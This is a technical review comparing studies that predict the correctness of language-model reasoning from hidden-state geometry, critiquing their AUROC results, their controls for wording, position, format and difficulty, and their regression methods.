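Vilas and colleagues tested distances and angles between layers as baselines for their Latent-Trajectory signals. They computed each layer measure separately in every segment of the chain of thought and averaged the results. The three models were all trained to write long reasoning traces, unlike those in the original study. The tasks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 and a set of route-planning problems. The AUROCs for the angle were:

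| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.392 | 0.685 | 0.740 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 0.663 | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.509 | 0.878 | 0.727 |

The angle's AUROC averages 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.14. That is close to what the angle alone achieved in the original mathematics tests, and better than the layer distance, which averaged 0.58. On GPQA, however, the angle did not predict whether Qwen3's answers were correct, and the relationship was reversed for the DeepSeek model, with larger angles going with correct answers. The direction for Qwen3 on route planning is uncertain, because the correlation printed beside its AUROC has the opposite sign from what the other entries imply. The high value of 0.878 is based on only 30 problems with five attempts each.

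Layer distance was even less stable than the angle. On those 30 AIME problems, it scored 0.795 for the DeepSeek model and 0.295 for Qwen3. A rule that prefers responses with more movement between layers would have tended to favor correct answers from the DeepSeek model but incorrect ones from Qwen3.

In contrast to Vilas and colleagues, *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the signal in reasoning models lies mainly in how far hidden states move, rather than in their direction. Its score, StALT, uses distances between hidden states across layers and across tokens. Replacing the distances with cosine similarities made the score much weaker on reasoning models, including the Qwen3 family. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the cosine versions sometimes matched or beat the original. The two results can both be right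 because StALT and the layer measures of Vilas and colleagues have different formulas, but they don't establish whether direction or distance is the better predictor in general.

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) tested Chain-of-Embedding itself on 86 MATH problems with two Qwen2.5 models. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC.

| Model and part of response | CoE-R | CoE-C |
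|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, first 20% | 0.33 [0.27, 0.40] | 0.60 [0.55, 0.64] |
| 0.5 billion parameters, all | 0.51 [0.46, 0.56] | 0.75 [0.69, 0.80] |
| 7 billion parameters, first 20% | 0.53 [0.43, 0.62] | 0.56 [0.46, 0.66] |
| 7 billion parameters, all | 0.75 [0.65, 0.83] | 0.76 [0.67, 0.83] |

CoE-C replicates well on complete responses, scoring almost exactly its original average for mathematics. CoE-R does not replicate on the smaller model, where it is no better than guessing on complete responses and clearly worse than guessing on the first fifth. This looks like the same failure as on Qwen1.5-7B, and the angle term is the likely cause, though Masoomi and colleagues did not score it separately. Their own classifier, which uses movement across tokens at one layer, reached 0.87 and 0.91 on complete responses, but unlike Chain-of-Embedding it had the advantage of training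 on labelled answers.

Even the successful replication may reflect problem difficulty. Half of the 86 problems came from the easiest level of MATH and half from the hardest. The 7-billion-parameter model got 96% of its attempts right on the easy half and 48% on the hard half. Given these rates, the easy-or-hard label alone would predict correctness with an AUROC of about 0.80, counting ties as half, which is slightly higher than CoE-C's 0.76. A score that tracked only difficulty could therefore have done just as well on these problems, though this doesn't prove that CoE-C tracks difficulty.

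## Movement of the mean during a chain of thought

Chain-of-Embedding averages hidden states over the whole response before comparing anything, so it can't show whether they change between the start and end of a solution. Other studies track the states through the text, some by averaging over segments and others by using individual tokens or the last token of each reasoning step. Most find that the states move differently in correct and incorrect responses, but their results conflict on whether they move more or less in correct ones.

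### Three signals from segment means

Vilas and colleagues cut each reasoning trace into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each segment, separately at every layer. Call the segment means at one layer s(1) to s(N). The drift u = s(N) − s(1) is the overall change from the first segment to the last, and the update v(n) = s(n) − s(n−1) is the change from one segment to the next. The three Latent-Trajectory signals are:

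Net Change = ‖u‖ / N

Cumulative Change = ‖v(2)‖ + … + ‖v(N)‖

Aligned Change = average cosine similarity between each v(n) and u

Averaging each signal over the layers gives one score per trace.

Suppose the means of four segments are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). Net Change is 3/4, Cumulative Change is 3 and Aligned Change is 1. If the means are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) instead, Cumulative Change is still 3, but Net Change falls to 1/4 and Aligned Change to 1/3. The signals overlap because the updates always add up to the drift. Aligned Change measures how straight the path is, and when all the updates have the same length, as they do here, it equals the length of the drift divided by Cumulative Change.

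Net, Cumulative and Aligned Change do not measure the direction of the mean itself. Adding the same large vector to every segment mean leaves all three unchanged, so they are unaffected by the shared component that distorts raw angles. But two responses whose means drift in opposite directions can get identical scores. And if the segment means only fluctuated at random around a fixed average, a longer trace would still have lower Net and Aligned Change and higher Cumulative Change.

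Correct traces had higher Net and Aligned Change and lower Cumulative Change. The AUROCs below give the signals in that order, with the sign of Cumulative Change reversed:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.688 / 0.690 / 0.670 | 0.757 / 0.697 / 0.755 | 0.641 / 0.687 / 0.662 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 0.744 / 0.740 / 0.744 | 0.755 / 0.786 / 0.755 | 0.625 / 0.785 / 0.733 |
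| Qwen3-14B | 0.671 / 0.655 / 0.635 | 0.921 / 0.947 / 0.909 | 0.637 / 0.748 / 0.679 |

The reported averages are 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73. Without Qwen3's unusually high values on the 30 AIME problems, they would be about 0.69, 0.72 and 0.70. That is only slightly better than the 0.67 that the angle between layers reached in the same experiments. The larger advantage is consistency, since no signal changes sign between models or tasks. (The Net and Aligned figures for Phi-4 on GPQA and AIME match to three decimals, which may be a copying error.)

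### Choosing among attempts at one problem

These AUROCs pool all the problems in a dataset, so they mostly compare a correct answer to one problem with an incorrect answer to another. Five attempts at one problem can produce at most six pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt, so thirty problems give at most 180. If 75 of the 150 responses were correct, there would be 5,625 pairs in total. At least 96.8% of them would be between different problems, and a score that only recognized easy problems could do well on those.

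Choosing among attempts at the same problem is a better test, because a score that only tracked difficulty would do no better than a random pick. Vilas and colleagues ran two selection experiments. In the first, which is only partly a test of this kind, they sampled attempts one at a time and accepted the first attempt whose signal passed a threshold, or took a majority vote if none of five passed. They set the threshold using labelled answers from 30% of the problems.

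Compared with always taking a majority vote over five attempts, this used up to 70% fewer tokens (48% fewer on average) and raised accuracy by a reported average of 2.6%. A signal that measured only problem difficulty could also save tokens, without distinguishing between attempts. It would accept the first attempt at every easy problem, where that attempt is probably right, and use voting only for hard ones.

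The accuracy gain is harder to explain by difficulty alone, but it comes mostly from AIME. The reported gains average about 5.6 percentage points on AIME, 1.6 on route planning and 0.2 on GPQA. The paper also appears to score the two methods on different sets of problems. The majority-vote accuracies on AIME correspond to 17, 24 and 21 correct answers out of all 30 problems, while the new method's accuracies are multiples of 1/63, which fits three test sets of 21 problems each. Some of the gain may therefore depend on which problems were in the test sets. Picking the shortest of the five answers also raised Qwen3's accuracy on AIME by 10 points, although it lowered accuracy for the other two models.

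The second experiment is a better test. The researchers started five attempts at each problem, stopped them after 2,000 tokens, and computed the signals on the partial traces. A trained classifier then picked one attempt to finish. Because all five partial traces were the same length, the classifier could not use length so far to choose between them.

The chosen attempt beat the majority vote in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, and used 61% fewer tokens on average. Accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +6.7 points. This is surprisingly good, given that the pooled AUROCs were only a little above 0.6 at 4,000 tokens. But the paper doesn't explain how the classifier's training and test problems were separated, and the classifier was a random forest, which can easily memorize small datasets. On AIME, the gains are also only one or two extra problems out of 30.

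### Distances and angles between tokens

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* argues that averaging over long segments hides short bursts of activity. Its score, StALT, therefore compares each token's hidden state with the previous token's. At token t and layer l, it uses two distances:

time change = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

layer change = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖

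StALT uses the layer changes at each token to weight the layers, giving the most active layers the most weight. The score is the weighted time change, averaged over all tokens. For the Qwen3 models, using only the most active layer at each token gives practically the same AUROC. In effect, the score measures the average jump between neighbouring tokens at each token's most active layer.

On the Qwen3 models, StALT's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.69 to 0.78 on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A token count did about equally well on both benchmarks. StALT was weaker on two other reasoning models and close to chance on two models without reasoning training.

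The paper's case for distance over direction rests on the cosine versions of its measures, whose AUROCs on reasoning models often fell far below 0.5. But an AUROC that low is not a weak result. Cosine similarity is high when two states point the same way, so it runs opposite to distance, and the scores need a change of sign before the two can be compared. These are the results on GSM8K for time changes averaged equally over the layers:

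| Model | Distance | Cosine similarity | Cosine, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

After the sign change, direction predicts correctness about as well as distance on all five reasoning models, the first five in the table. Distance does slightly better on the harder mathematics of MATH-500, where it leads by 0.03 to 0.07 on four of the five models and ties on the other. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that only magnitude matters.

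The similar results have a simple geometric explanation. If two hidden states both have length r and the angle between them is θ, the distance between them is

distance = 2r · sin(θ/2)

Distance and angle rank pairs of states in the same order when the states' lengths barely vary, and give different rankings only when the lengths change. For example, two states of length 10 at 60 degrees are 10 apart, and stretching both to length 12 increases the distance to 12 without changing the angle. A test of magnitude alone would have to score the lengths of the states separately.

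The cosine versions appear to succeed on the last two models in the table because of the same sign convention. In those models, correct responses have smaller token-to-token jumps than incorrect ones, whether measured by distance or angle. The main contrast in the table is with the reasoning models, where larger jumps go with correct answers. Someone using such a score without labels would have to know in advance which pattern a model follows.

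### Displacement, curvature and alignment

*Beyond Scalars* also works with single tokens, at the last layer, but first projects their states onto eight directions chosen with the help of correctness labels. These are directions in which the steps of correct traces vary a lot compared with those of incorrect ones. In this smaller space, the paper measures displacement, which is the distance from the first state to the last divided by the number of tokens, and curvature, which is meant to capture how sharply the path turns. If v is one step, w is the next and θ is the angle between them, the curvature formula simplifies to

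curvature = ‖w‖ · sin θ / ‖v‖²

Correct responses had higher displacement and lower curvature. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, the two measures together reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 on questions not used for fitting, compared with 0.68 to 0.82 for displacement alone and 0.65 to 0.79 for curvature alone. An ordinary linear probe trained on the same kind of labels did almost as well as the new method on MATH, scoring 0.747 against 0.749, but did worse on GPQA, scoring 0.76 against 0.83.

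Low curvature doesn't necessarily mean gentle turns. A complete reversal has a curvature of 0, because the sine of 180 degrees is 0. Curvature also depends on step length, although the paper calls the measure scale-invariant. A right-angle turn has a curvature of 1 when both steps have length 1, but only 0.5 when both have length 2. Correct responses could therefore have lower curvature simply because their steps are longer, which would fit the StALT results for reasoning models.

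The paper also reports that displacement, before dividing by the number of tokens, grows roughly as the number of tokens to the power 0.82 for correct responses and 0.53 for incorrect ones. A random walk would give 0.5. With ten times as many tokens, a correct response ends up about 6.6 times as far from its starting point, and an incorrect one about 3.4 times. The correctness labels helped to choose the projection in which these distances are measured, so the apparent contrast between progress and wandering may partly reflect that choice. Removing the projection made predictions only slightly worse in the two datasets reported for this model, so the projection can't be responsible for the whole signal. The paper does not report whether the growth rates stay the same without it.

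Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measures direction more directly by subtracting the last-layer state of each response's final prompt token from that of its final generated token. The alignment score is the cosine similarity between this displacement and the average displacement over all responses in the same domain. High alignment means the responses move in much the same direction.

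Anderson compared a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. Alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on legal questions but stayed at about 0.95 on grade-school mathematics. On programming, the larger model reached 0.63. Anderson interprets the legal result as a sign that the larger model has developed a standard way of reasoning about law.

The study does not test whether responses with higher alignment are more often correct, so the result provides little evidence about reasoning quality. High alignment could also come from the format. Each prompt ends with the same chat markers, and most tasks require the answer to follow a fixed label such as "Final:". If the responses begin and end with similar tokens, their displacements will point in similar directions even if the reasoning in between is unrelated.

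Anderson also found that consecutive token-to-token steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every domain and at both model sizes, and suggests that this zigzag comes from the interplay between attention and the other parts of each layer. A simpler possibility is that neighbouring tokens are just different words. If every state were an independent random draw around a fixed average, an unusually high value would tend to have lower values on both sides, and the expected similarity between consecutive steps would be about −0.5. The observed value is close to that, so the zigzag may have little to do with reasoning.

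### States at the end of each step

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follows the steps of the solution instead of fixed blocks of text. The researchers prompted three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to label their steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and recorded the hidden state at the token just before each label and before the final answer marker. Each recording is a single state, but it comes after a complete step and so can carry information about all the work up to that point.

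The hidden states for different steps occupy different regions. Linear probes identified Step 1 with over 99% accuracy at every layer, and later steps became easy to identify at deeper layers. The regions already existed in the base model, before any instruction or reasoning training. Probes trained on the labelled format were also 83% to 93% accurate on responses written without formatting instructions, so they were not just detecting the word "Step". A state's location depends heavily on how far the solution has progressed, so some movement is normal whether the reasoning is good or bad.

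Sun and colleagues then measured how far the last-layer state moves between steps on GSM8K, using the instruction-tuned model:

| Transition | Distance, correct | Distance, incorrect | Cosine distance, correct | Cosine distance, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Second-last to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

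Correct and incorrect solutions start almost identically and diverge late. Of these studies, this one gives the clearest comparison of direction and magnitude because it reports both for the same transitions, and they agree. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so the last row corresponds to turns of roughly 50 degrees in correct solutions and 45 degrees in incorrect ones. The difference is statistically reliable, but an average difference of five degrees is weak evidence about any single response.

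A classifier trained on the late states themselves predicted correctness much better. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 at its best layer and averaged 0.83 over all layers, compared with about 0.63 for features from the first steps. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that correctness depends on both the model's final state and how the model reaches it. But using only the state before the answer marker gave an average of 0.81, so adding the last movement raised the average by only about 0.02.

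The signal comes at the answer marker, after the model has finished its steps, which also limits what it can show about the reasoning. In a grade-school problem, the last step has usually computed the answer already, so a classifier could be detecting how well the answer fits the question, or how confident the model is in it, without detecting where the reasoning went wrong. The distances could also reflect the number of steps. If incorrect solutions tend to have a different number, their last step starts from a different region, and that alone will change its distance to the answer marker. The number of steps did predict correctness somewhat, with an AUROC of 0.65.

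### Predicting correctness from the first fifth

Masoomi and colleagues' classifier predicted correctness from the first 20% of a response's tokens, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.88 on three Qwen2.5 models. A signal this early is more useful for stopping a bad attempt than one that appears only at the end. The classifier uses the mean hidden state, the spread around that mean, the first and last states, the average velocity, and the average and spread of the step lengths. Velocity is the change from one token's state to the next, including its direction. The average velocity equals the last state minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because the intermediate states cancel.

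This classifier is the only method here that uses the mean hidden state itself as a predictor. Its main AUROCs come from all the features together, so they don't show how much the mean contributes. The features also include the first state, which is computed before the model writes any reasoning. If that state helps the prediction, it probably does so by encoding something about the question.

Other results in the same paper make difficulty a likely candidate. Masoomi and colleagues define the effective dimension of a response as the number of independent directions needed to account for a chosen share of the variance in its hidden states. If the variances along three directions are 6, 3 and 1, two directions account for 90%, so the effective dimension at that level is 2. If the three variances are equal, the effective dimension is 3. This measure describes the shape of the path and does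 not depend on the location of the mean. It distinguished easy problems from hard ones with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 on the three models.

The classifier was tested on new questions, which shows that it hasn't memorized particular problems. But this test doesn't rule out that it has learned to tell the easy problems among the 86 from the hard ones.

### Does correct reasoning move more or less?

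The studies use similar words, such as "movement" and "trajectory", for quite different quantities:

| Measure | What it compares | What it captures | In correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net Change (Vilas and colleagues) | First and last segment means | Magnitude | Higher |
| Cumulative Change | Successive segment means | Magnitude, summed over the path | Lower |
| Aligned Change | Each update and the overall drift | Path shape | Higher |
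| StALT | Neighbouring tokens | Magnitude | Higher in reasoning models |
| Displacement (*Beyond Scalars*) | First and last tokens | Magnitude | Higher |
| Curvature | Consecutive token steps | Path shape and step length | Lower |
| Alignment (Anderson) | Each displacement and the average one | Direction of movement | Not tested |
| Step distances (Sun and colleagues) | States at the ends of steps | Magnitude and direction | Higher in late steps |
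| Effective dimension (Masoomi and colleagues) | All token states in a response | Path shape | Tested against difficulty |

The most literal measure of a shift in mean direction during reasoning would be the angle between an early and a late mean hidden state, but none of these results is that angle. The closest evidence on direction is the cosine results for StALT and the step distances, which both come from single tokens.

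Some of the disagreements come from differences in how the studies total or average movement. Vilas and colleagues found less total movement in correct responses, while StALT found more movement per token. Both can be true if, for example, a correct response makes 10 steps of length 3 and an incorrect one makes 30 steps of length 2. The correct response then has the longer average step but half the total movement, 30 against 60.

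Results also conflict for the same model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, correct solutions make smaller jumps between neighbouring tokens in the StALT paper but larger moves between late steps in the study by Sun and colleagues. The two measurements are on different scales, and small jumps between tokens can add up to a large move between steps. Still, no general rule such as "correct reasoning moves more" holds even within one model. Any such claim has to specify the scale, the layer and the part of the response.

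### When the score and accuracy come apart

All the AUROCs above measure correlations across responses produced under fixed conditions. They would be much the same whether sound reasoning caused the movement, easy problems led to both the movement and the correct answers, or successful solutions just used different words. Testing more models and benchmarks can show how widely a correlation holds, but to separate these explanations, researchers have to change something and see whether the signal changes.

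In the StALT paper, switching on Qwen3-4B's thinking mode raised both StALT and accuracy on 472 mathematics problems with integer answers. On GPQA Diamond, it also raised accuracy, but StALT fell back to the base model's level. The paper suggests that recalling facts and comparing answer options weaken the signal on this benchmark.

In another experiment, the researchers put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt. Accuracy rose as they supplied more of the solution, but StALT fell among both correct and incorrect responses. Fine-tuning the model on solutions to the same problems also lowered StALT while slightly improving accuracy. The researchers think StALT tracks how much work the model does internally, which decreases when the solution is already available. That is plausible, but a model can also do a lot of work on a bad argument. A drop in StALT could mean that the reasoning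 got worse or that the problem became easier for the model.

*Beyond Scalars* also used its measure as a training reward, adding a small bonus for high displacement and low curvature to a standard reward for correct answers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.7% to 44.0% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 67.8% to 71.2% for one with 1.5 billion. The bonus may have helped for reasons unrelated to reasoning quality. It divides displacement by the number of tokens, which favours shorter answers. The paper notes that it also breaks ties when every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, where the standard reward gives the model nothing to learn from. Training the same models with a bonus for brevity, or with random tie-breaking, would show how much of the gain depends on the geometry.

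## How much words, position and format explain

Researchers can test some rival explanations without changing the text or the model, by measuring how well they can predict a label from the words in a response, the position of a passage or the dataset a question came from. The results depend heavily on the label, and most of the careful studies use labels other than correctness.

### Three tools for surface features

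The simplest tool is a text-only classifier, which predicts the label from the text without any hidden states. A common version uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It counts the words and short phrases in each text, gives less weight to those that occur in most texts, and learns how strongly each one predicts a label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if the probe is more accurate than both a text-only classifier and a constant guess of the most common label. If the more accurate of these two baselines scores 82%, a probe with 90% accuracy adds 8 points.

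The rule is only as strict as the text-only classifier. A model computes its hidden states from the text, so a good enough classifier with the same text could in principle match any probe. If a probe beats a classifier that uses word counts, this shows that the hidden states make something easier to extract, such as word order or the similarity of synonyms, but not that they contain anything missing from the text.

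The results also depend on the choice of test examples. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a user's request calls for, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched all three aspects of the label. The probes scored 94% on ordinary requests, against 86% for the best text-only method. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes scored 60%, against 39% for text-only. Their lead grew, so the probes must use more than the word patterns available to the text-only methods. But their accuracy fell by 34 points, so either they also relied on the usual wording or the misleading requests were harder in other ways.

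Researchers can use regression to remove a surface variable from the hidden states before giving them to the probe. For each entry of the hidden state, they fit a line that predicts the entry from the variable, then subtract the prediction. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this with prompt length, which on its own predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will succeed. If an entry rises by 0.02 for every extra token, the correction subtracts 2 more from it for a prompt 100 tokens longer.

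This kind of regression removes only linear relationships. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes became worse at identifying a token from its hidden state at some depths, but cautions that the state may still be sensitive to the word there. A linear method can therefore miss lexical information that still affects the hidden states.

The third tool is matching, which compares examples that have similar vocabulary but different labels. It doesn't assume linear relationships, but it controls only for the kind of similarity the researcher measures.

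### Kinds of reasoning operation

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* applies text-only classifiers and matching to eight kinds of reasoning operation: extracting information from the problem, translating it into formulas, decomposing the problem into smaller ones, recalling a rule, deduction, algebra, arithmetic and stating the final answer. The labels identify which operation a passage performs, not whether it is performed correctly, and the main analysis uses only responses with correct final answers. GPT-5 assigned the labels, which matched those chosen by the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

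The researchers averaged the hidden states over up to 50 tokens of each passage. They scored new passages along the difference in means between one operation and all the others, after a projection that sharpens the contrast between labels. (For Qwen3-8B, leaving out the sharpening made practically no difference.) The AUROCs below are averages over the eight operations:

| Model | Position alone | Words alone | Mean hidden states |
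|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Position alone predicts better than chance, but it can't be the main explanation. When the researchers compared only passages from the same fifth of a trace, the hidden states of Qwen3-8B still gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97.

A text-only classifier comes much closer to matching the hidden states, and the remaining gap may also be partly lexical. The classifier received only the words of the passage, while the hidden states also carry information from everything before it. It also learned from at most 300 passages per operation. That may be too few to learn that "compute" and "evaluate" often serve the same purpose, which a pretrained model's hidden states probably already encode.

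To separate words from operations more directly, the researchers compared each passage with two others, one with similar words but a different operation and one with different words but the same operation. For all eight operations, the passage with the same operation typically had the closer score, the opposite of what we would expect if the score followed vocabulary. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for five operations, but not for recall, algebra or arithmetic.

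The decomposition results show a weakness in this test. Decomposition is the only operation for which words alone slightly outperformed the hidden states on one of the paper's two measures, because its passages use stock phrases. Yet every decomposition passage tested passed the matching test. The test matched passages on their overall word counts, and two passages can share most of their words while only one contains the stock phrase, so the score could still depend on that phrase.

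A further test addresses such phrases by using only passages that contain words typical of a different operation. The AUROC was still 0.919 on Qwen3-8B and 0.884 on Qwen2.5-7B, so a misleading cue word alone usually does not change the result. But many of these passages may also contain cue words for their own operation, and the paper reports no text-only score for them.

Context clearly matters as well. In the early layers of Qwen3-8B, common words such as "is", "of" and "so" had mostly the same scores whatever the operation, but in the middle layers their scores separated by operation. The surrounding words could explain this separation, but the words themselves can't, because they are the same for each operation.

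The result most relevant to reasoning quality comes from traces with wrong final answers, in which the researchers had GPT-5 mark the passages that contained errors, such as bad arithmetic or invalid logic. Directions computed from correct responses identified the operation in these passages with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.971 for error-free passages from the same traces. For arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.980 with errors and 0.989 without. A mean hidden state can therefore be a very clear sign that the model is doing arithmetic but little indication of whether the arithmetic is right.

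*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looked for a direction that separates reasoning that leads to correct answers from reasoning that doesn't. It found a strong signal but concluded that the signal is entangled with the type of reasoning, such as planning or recalling facts, and that different types probably need different directions. If so, the difference in means between correct and incorrect responses partly depends on how much planning, recall and calculation each group contains.

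### Reasoning text and answer text

Some models write a long, exploratory chain of thought between special markers and then a polished answer. A blog study of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, computed the difference between the mean hidden states of the tokens in these two parts. Since words such as "wait" are common in the first part and rare in the second, the difference could reflect only word frequencies.

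The study's control makes it possible to separate the two effects. For each word v that occurs in both parts, let r(v) and a(v) be its average hidden states in the reasoning and the answer, and f(v) and g(v) its frequencies there. The difference in means over these words is then exactly

Σ ½[f(v) + g(v)] · [a(v) − r(v)] + Σ [g(v) − f(v)] · ½[a(v) + r(v)]

The first sum is the change in the states of the same words. The second is the effect of using some words more often and others less. The control subtracts the midpoint ½[a(v) + r(v)] from every occurrence of v, which removes the second sum and leaves the first.

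On 100 grade-school problems, the corrected direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with the original one. Roughly 77% of the original vector's squared length therefore lies along the corrected direction, so word frequencies can't account for most of the shift.

But the correction accounts for the word at each position, not the words around it. Format can also cause a shift that isn't lexical. Every token of the answer comes after the marker that closes the chain of thought, so the hidden states may mainly reflect that the marker has appeared.

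### When regression removes the label too

Sahoo and colleagues trained a probe to identify whether a question given to Qwen3-14B is deductive, inductive or abductive. The probe uses the hidden state at the question's last token, not a mean over tokens. They used regression to predict this state from the question's dataset, its number of answer options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

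The experiment can't support that conclusion, because each reasoning type came from a single dataset: LogiQA 2.0 supplied the deductive questions, ARC-Challenge the inductive ones and αNLI the abductive ones. Suppose the three groups average 5, 3 and 1 along some axis. Regressing out the dataset subtracts each group's average, so all three become 0. This happens whether the differences came from the layout of the questions or from three distinct ways of reasoning. A linear probe depends on differences between group averages, so its accuracy was almost certain to fall to chance.

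The result shows that the type of reasoning can't be separated from the dataset in these data. The model may still represent the type, but the original 100% isn't evidence for separate types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may remove real signal. They leave to future work a milder version that would regress out only option count and response length.

The paper's other checks don't settle the question. The probe still distinguished the two four-option datasets almost perfectly, so it doesn't need option count for that. A classifier that used only the number of options scored 33.3%, which the paper cites as a sign that option count is easy to exploit. But 33.3% is chance, and such a classifier should reach about 67%, because only αNLI has two options and a guess between the other two datasets is right half the time.

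The researchers also compared the model's written reasoning with short descriptions of the three types. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases. The paper treats this as barely above chance, but with several hundred questions it is too far above 33.3% to be luck. The written reasoning does seem to differ slightly between the groups, though again either the type of reasoning or the dataset could be responsible. (A small steering test in the same paper found no significant effect.)

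Regression is more informative when the surface variable and the label vary independently in at least some examples. Prompt length in the programming study suits regression better, since both short and long prompts can lead to success or failure. To use regression on types of reasoning, researchers would need several types within one dataset, or each type in several datasets.

Damirchi and colleagues report a subtler effect of format. They trained the same kind of classifier on raw hidden states and on the changes in those states between layers. The raw-state classifier did much worse on other datasets than the change-based one after training on OpenQA, but slightly better after training on ARC-Challenge. They attribute the poor result with OpenQA to the paragraph of background facts that usually precedes its questions. That is plausible, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

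### Angles and keywords

A*-Thought-V2 compares words directly with angles. For each solution, it reduces the hidden states of the question, the steps and the final solution to three dimensions. It then measures the angle between each step's movement and the straight line from question to solution. A small angle means the step moves towards the solution, and an angle above 90 degrees means it moves away.

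The third column below, which is not from the paper, gives the share of steps that would fall in each interval if their directions were random. For angles from a to b in three dimensions, this share is (cos a − cos b)/2.

| Angle | Share of steps | Share if random | Some typical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 7.6% | 6.7% | hence, simplify, substitute |
| 30–60° | 18.5% | 18.3% | thus, yields, check |
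| 60–90° | 24.7% | 25.0% | compute, solve, then |
| 90–120° | 24.5% | 25.0% | verify, wait, wrong |
| 120–150° | 17.8% | 18.3% | but, however, mistake |
| 150–180° | 7.0% | 6.7% | maybe, perhaps, reconsider |

The keywords generally shift from "hence" at small angles to "wait" and "maybe" at large ones, although "wait compute" is among the keywords for the smallest angles. The paper doesn't report how often each word occurs in each interval, so the strength of the link between words and angles is unknown. The share of steps in each interval is within one percentage point of what random directions would produce, so the steps taken together hardly point towards the solution.

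The table also provides little evidence about how a model reasons internally. By default, the hidden states come from a small, 0.8-billion-parameter model that processes finished solutions, not from the model that wrote them, so the angles describe how another model represents the text. The analysis also doesn't compare correct solutions with incorrect ones.

Words like those at the large angles have some connection with errors. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that incorrect explanations contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "believe". The paper suggests that models use this language as filler when they lack a clear argument. Difficult questions could also produce both more hedging and more mistakes. Either way, an angle that tracked hedging words could predict errors without measuring the quality of the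 reasoning. Neither paper tests both the link between angles and words and the link between words and errors on the same responses.

### Correct and incorrect answers

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* makes the most direct comparison for correctness. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement in a synthetic logic puzzle was true, false or unknown. The researcher averaged the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of the response, excluding responses in which a detector found an answer within those tokens. A linear probe used these means to predict whether the eventual answer would be right.

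Three text-only classifiers received the same question and the same 48 tokens. One used TF-IDF, and the other two were language models fine-tuned to predict correctness, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B. A dash marks a result the paper doesn't report.

| Comparison | Mean hidden states | TF-IDF | DeBERTa | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of questions | 0.758 | 0.641 | 0.770 | 0.552 |
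| First set, judged by the first answer stated | 0.777 | – | 0.523 | 0.617 |
| Second, harder set | 0.683 | – | 0.701 | 0.651 |
| Second set, attempts at the same question | 0.740 | 0.75 | 0.719 | 0.616 |

DeBERTa matched the probe on the first set, so the visible text contained about as much usable information as the probe extracted. This doesn't show that the signal is lexical, because DeBERTa takes word order into account and could pick up a faulty inference as well as a telltale phrase. TF-IDF is much closer to a measure of word choice, and the probe clearly beat it on the first set.

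The match with DeBERTa is also fragile. In some responses, the last answer differs from the first. When the researcher judged responses by the first answer instead of the last, only 77 of 1,745 labels changed, but DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523. The test data contained only 45 incorrect responses under the original labels and 29 under the new ones, and the researcher fine-tuned each language model with a single random seed. DeBERTa matched the probe again on the second set, which makes the overall finding more credible.

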